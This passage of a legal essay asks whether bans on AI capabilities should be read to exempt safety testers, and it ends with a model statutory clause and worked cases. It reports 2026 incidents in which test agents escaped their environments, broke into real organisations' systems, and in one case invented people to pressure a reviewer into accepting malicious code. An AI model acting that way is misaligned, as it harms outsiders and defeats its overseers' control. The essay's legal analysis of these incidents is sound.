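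A favourable answer would help but would not be conclusive. The European Commission describes its earlier guidelines on prohibited practices as non-binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. National authorities would probably follow the new guidelines in most cases, so the guidelines would work somewhat like the American Justice Department's policy on security research. However, they could not create a defence in a country whose criminal law has none.

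National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the bans together, and fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover. An evaluator would be unlikely to face a fine near the maximum. But individuals and organisations can also submit complaints or go to court themselves, and recital 16 preserves people's existing rights over their image and privacy. A politician who learned that a laboratory had generated nude pictures of her could therefore sue, even if regulators thought the test was worthwhile.

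## Should a ban that is silent be read to allow safety evaluation?

The European Union mentioned red-teaming for one of its two bans, but many laws don't mention it. A judge then has to decide whether an evaluator who did what the text forbids has committed a crime. There is a good case for exempting her if her test can't hurt anyone outside the laboratory. But in the summer of 2026, several AI companies and a British government institute disclosed that their safety tests had reached outsiders' computers, which makes a general exemption for well-meaning testers harder to defend.

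### Why a court should spare the tester

A legislature that bans a dangerous AI capability presumably wants fewer systems to have it. Developers can't repair or withhold such a system until someone discovers what it can do. If the ban covers testers, law-abiding developers will stop testing for the capability, and the ban may increase the number of dangerous systems that reach the public.

A judge shouldn't read much into a ban's silence on testing either, because legislators often write a ban before anyone knows how testing will work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran some security tests in which *AI agents*, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, could use the open internet. It also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* describes these choices as common practice in the field. After an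 incident in July 2026, AISI decided that staff must justify internet access each time. If Parliament had written a detailed testing clause a year earlier, it might well have approved the old method. A court deciding a case later can consider what testers have learned.

Some laws also require companies to test. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act makes providers of the riskiest general-purpose models assess and reduce risks, document their safety tests and report serious incidents, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). Courts generally try to read two laws so that people can obey both. But the duty to test helps an evaluator less than the warrant helped Kirby, because Article 55 doesn't order anyone to produce a forbidden output, and a provider can often learn enough from lawful stand-ins. If stand-ins can't answer the question, the company can't obey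 both Article 55 and the ban.

The evaluator can also invoke the rule of lenity, which resolves real doubt about what a ban covers in her favour. Bans on AI capabilities leave more room for honest disagreement about their scope than an old statute does, because they rely on words such as "generator" that few courts have interpreted.

### Why a court should leave it to the legislature

Arkansas enacted a testing clause in 2025, and in 2026 the United Kingdom enacted a power to create one. One legislature's choice is poor evidence of what another intended, but later drafters have these examples to copy. Silence in a ban passed in 2027 would therefore count against testers more than silence in the Protection of Children Act 1978 does.

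Legislators are also debating how far to protect AI companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told American lawmakers that he opposed a "liability exemption" for AI laboratories, according to the Los Angeles Times article *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026). He was talking about liability in general rather than testing. Still, a judge can hardly assume that Congress would have granted a protection for testing without debate if it had considered the question.

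Intruders could also abuse a broad implied exemption by claiming to be testers. In October 2026 Anthropic reported a leak of names, email addresses and other details from about a hundred South Korean business accounts. It said that an American cybersecurity startup called Cathedral had used a flaw in outside software to enter its internal systems without permission. South Korea's privacy regulator opened a formal investigation, as 안 and 서 (2026) report in *개보위, 앤트로픽 개인정보 유출 사고 정식 조사 착수*. Whatever Cathedral's reasons were, almost any security company could describe an intrusion like this as a test. Under a broad implied exemption, a court would have to decide whether to believe the company, after the customers' details had already leaked.

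An exemption that a court recognizes only at trial also favors less careful evaluators over careful ones. A careful evaluator asks a lawyer first, hears that the law is uncertain and doesn't run the test, while a less careful one runs it and hopes for a sympathetic judge. If the defendant wins, later testers can rely on the ruling, but someone has to risk prison to get it.

The most serious objection is that some acts hurt people whatever the motive. This objection decided much of the Boland litigation, where making the pictures was itself the injury. It can also apply to computer-security testing. A model can attack an imaginary company without hurting anyone, but in 2026 some of the targets turned out to be real.

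### Tests that reached real people

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes exercises in which a model had to find a hidden piece of information on a made-up company's network. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access. It did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment.

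Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems or caused harmful software to run there. The six runs affected three organisations. In the most serious incident, the model obtained login details and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, software a model had published ran on 15 real systems. In the third, the model stopped after concluding that its target was real. Anthropic managed to contact two of the organisations before publishing its account, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

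In AISI's incident, the agents had internet access because AISI had deliberately allowed it. AISI ran one security challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the reviewer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only an alert human had prevented it.

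All these testers had a protective purpose, and AISI also had official status. A court that exempted anyone testing for safety would have exempted them all. So neither purpose nor status can determine the limit of an implied exemption.

Suppose a law made it an offence to operate "an AI system able to attack computer networks without human direction". A court could reasonably exempt a laboratory that ran such a system on an isolated network of fictional companies, because the ban exists to protect real companies. It should be much less willing to exempt a laboratory that left the system connected to the internet, because that test creates the danger the ban is meant to prevent.

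The incidents also support the case for testing. AISI had never before seen an agent deceive people in the real world so clearly without specific prompting, and it is better for a laboratory to discover this than for a criminal. A sealed test might not have revealed it. Anthropic wants a wider discussion of how much realism is worth the risk of internet access. Judges have no special knowledge of that question, which is a good reason for them to keep any exemption narrow.

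### What the law has done about the incidents

By late September, the FBI had not announced an investigation. Its director, Kash Patel, suggested that it would focus on people who create models intending to commit crimes. Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, told the Associated Press that it would be hard to attribute an agent's intrusion to a company that had never wanted one.

Leonard Bailey, who helped develop the Justice Department's policy on good-faith security research, similarly said in CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) that he would not consider a charge under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as it stands. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, disagreed. He argued that only the first company could claim it didn't know its agents might do this, and that any company that lets it happen again acts at least knowingly. His argument seems better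 suited to proving carelessness, because a company may know that its agents sometimes escape without knowing that one is entering a particular computer.

Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), a commentary on the incidents, suggests that a company could be liable under a recklessness provision in the same Act if it deliberately disables a model's safeguards and leaves the model connected to an outside network. An evaluator who copied AISI's set-up would fit that description. But the provision still requires that someone *intentionally* accessed a computer without authorisation, and recklessness is enough only for the resulting damage.

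The mental element may therefore protect these testers without any implied exemption. An evaluator whose badly sealed test breaks into three companies may have committed no federal crime because she didn't intend the break-ins, while an evaluator who deliberately generates one illegal picture of an invented child, encrypts it and reports the fault probably has committed a federal crime. The law then gives more protection to the test that hurt outsiders, which is rather strange, even though criminal law has good reasons for treating deliberate acts more severely than accidents.

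Civil law is stricter. On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's anti-hacking law over the July intrusion at Hugging Face. It also cited a rule that defendants can't escape liability by arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The rule applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the system, so it could cover an outside evaluator as well as the company that hired her.

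OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. One difficulty is that the rule concerns harm "to the plaintiff". According to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026), the nonprofit doesn't claim that an AI agent has hacked it. It bases its right to sue on the state's unfair competition law instead. Hugging Face has no plans to sue.

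California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a larger case on 16 November, alleging unfair business practices and public nuisance. His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The state argues in its complaint that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*). If the case reaches judgment, a court may have to weigh the benefits of an evaluation against the danger to outsiders, much as it would when deciding how far an implied exemption should go.

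Bonta objects to how OpenAI tested its models. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. Florida has also sued, and wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party (Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026)). Such an order would create more work for outside evaluators without clarifying what they may lawfully do.

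The European Commission was planning formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in early December over AI agent escapes, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. The AI Act has exemptions for research, but the same people said the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research (Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*).

Outside evaluators should also consider who pays if a test goes wrong. Meta blamed a similar incident on a misconfiguration by Irregular. The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* notes that victims might sue several companies over one breach, and those companies could then bring claims against each other. An evaluator's contract should therefore name the person responsible for checking that the test environment is sealed.

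Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to close the gap in criminal law with a bill that would apply the federal hacking statute to anyone who knowingly runs an AI agent that recklessly causes damage or loss. Developers would be liable if they failed to add reasonable safeguards to an agent they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* mentions no exception for testing. An evaluator who keeps her test sealed may not need one for the offence of running an agent, because she damages nobody's computer. When a ban targets harm instead of capability, courts have much less need to imply an exemption for testing.

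### A court, a minister or a statute?

If a ban on a *capability* does not mention safety evaluation, a court should read it as exempting a tester who contained the danger, hurt no identifiable person and had no lawful way to learn what the test was meant to show. This modest reading follows from the purpose of such a ban. The exemption should not extend to sexual images of real children. The argument is more evenly balanced for images of invented children, but where the legislature has already written a narrow defence, as Congress did in section 2252A, courts should leave it to the legislature to widen it.

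| Remedy | Whom it protects | How fast it works | How people could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow reading by a court | The defendant, and later testers doing similar work | After the test, often by years | Offenders claim that they were testing |
| Designation by a minister or regulator | Approved people and organisations | Slow to set up, but then gives an answer before the test | Officials favour large companies or exclude critics |
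| Statutory defence with conditions | Anyone who meets the conditions | From the day the law takes effect | Offenders prepare paperwork as a cover |

Courts can take many years to resolve a case. Boland made his exhibits in 2004, and judges were still deciding in 2020 whether he had to pay for them. A court also rules only on the facts in front of it, so an evaluator of image models may learn very little from a judgment about a language model and toxins.

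Designation gives the firmest assurance, and it suits material so harmful that few people should handle it. But an approved body can still run an unsafe test. AISI is the sort of body that a minister would approve, and its agents still tried to deceive strangers. Officials would have to inspect the test as well as the evaluator, and resist pressure from companies that would prefer a friendly evaluator to an academic who doubts their claims.

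A statutory defence can protect that academic without depending on anyone's goodwill, but a jury may disagree with her about whether she met its conditions. More precise conditions reduce this risk, but they go out of date faster. A legislature could combine a defence open to everyone for most tests with advance approval for the most harmful ones.

### A model clause

A short clause along those lines might read:

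> 1. A person commits no offence under this Act, or under the laws listed in the Schedule, by doing what is reasonably necessary to find out whether an AI system can do what this Act forbids or whether its safeguards prevent it.
> 2. This protection applies only if the tester:
>    - (a) sent the regulator a written plan at least 14 days before the test, or later with its agreement, and the regulator did not object. The plan must state the question, why lawful methods cannot answer it, and the maximum number of forbidden outputs;
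>    - (b) took all reasonable steps to keep the test from affecting outsiders, including an independent check beforehand and live monitoring by someone able to stop it;
>    - (c) used no real adult's likeness without consent, and no real child's likeness at all; and
>    - (d) kept the outputs secure, reported serious faults to anyone able to fix them, and destroyed the outputs by the date in the plan.
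> 3. If a test may produce sexual images of children, the regulator must first approve the plan in writing.
> 4. The protection extends to people who help with the test as the plan describes. It does not affect claims by anyone the test harms.
> 5. If the defendant produces evidence that she met these conditions, the prosecution must prove that she did not.
> 6. Nothing in this section implies that other conduct is an offence.

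Paragraph 2(b) is based on the 2026 incidents. Anthropic concluded that carefully checking every route to the internet and monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped reveal the problem sooner. AISI noticed its incident through general security monitoring because it had no live monitoring of the evaluation. The Schedule avoids the gap in the Arkansas law, which exempts testers from two offences but leaves them exposed to a third. Paragraph 5 follows *Ruan*, and paragraph 6 is meant to block the *expressio unius* argument that anyone the clause doesn't cover must be guilty.

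#### The researcher nobody hired

A freelance researcher doubts a company's claim that its freely downloadable model can't help anyone design a toxin. She wants to retrain a copy on her own computer to see how easily its refusals can be removed. The law bans creating a capability to help design toxins, and she has no employer, university or contract.

The clause doesn't require any of those. She sends the regulator her plan, asks a colleague to check that the computer is offline and arranges for someone to monitor the test. If the regulator doesn't object, she has something close to an assurance before she begins. The regulator's dated copy also shows that she wrote her plan before the test, unlike a man who writes a "test plan" after the police find an altered model on his laptop.

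She could still lose the protection. If harmless molecules would have answered her question, retraining the model on toxins wasn't reasonably necessary. If she posts the altered copy online to embarrass the company, she is no longer investigating anything and has broken the security condition.

The harder problem is a regulator that objects to every applicant it hasn't heard of. The defence would then protect only evaluators the regulator had chosen, as designation does. A legislature should require the regulator to give reasons and let applicants appeal, even though this would make the clause longer. Fourteen days may also be too long to wait if criminals are already adapting the model, so the regulator can agree to a shorter period.

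#### The test that gets out

A laboratory subject to the imaginary ban on systems able to attack networks sends in a plan to test an AI agent and receives no objection. During the test, the agent leaves the practice network and breaks into a hospital supplier's computers.

If the laboratory had deliberately given the agent unrestricted internet access, it would probably fail paragraph 2(b), because it could have allowed only the few connections the agent needed. It would also fail if the laboratory and its contractor had each assumed that the other had sealed the network, because an honest misunderstanding does not excuse the failure to check. Both results seem right. In either case, the laboratory would have to rely on the ordinary wording of the ban and on its own lack of intention.

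The case is much harder if the laboratory did check the network and had someone watching, but the agent escaped through a flaw that nobody knew about. OpenAI's models got out of their test environment through such a flaw in July, although California alleges that the company had ignored or missed earlier signs of escapes. The first laboratory to suffer such an escape might fairly say that it had taken every reasonable step. The next one would have to explain why it had trusted the same kind of barrier, and each incident would raise the standard. Even if the laboratory kept its defence to the criminal charge, the hospital supplier could still sue it.
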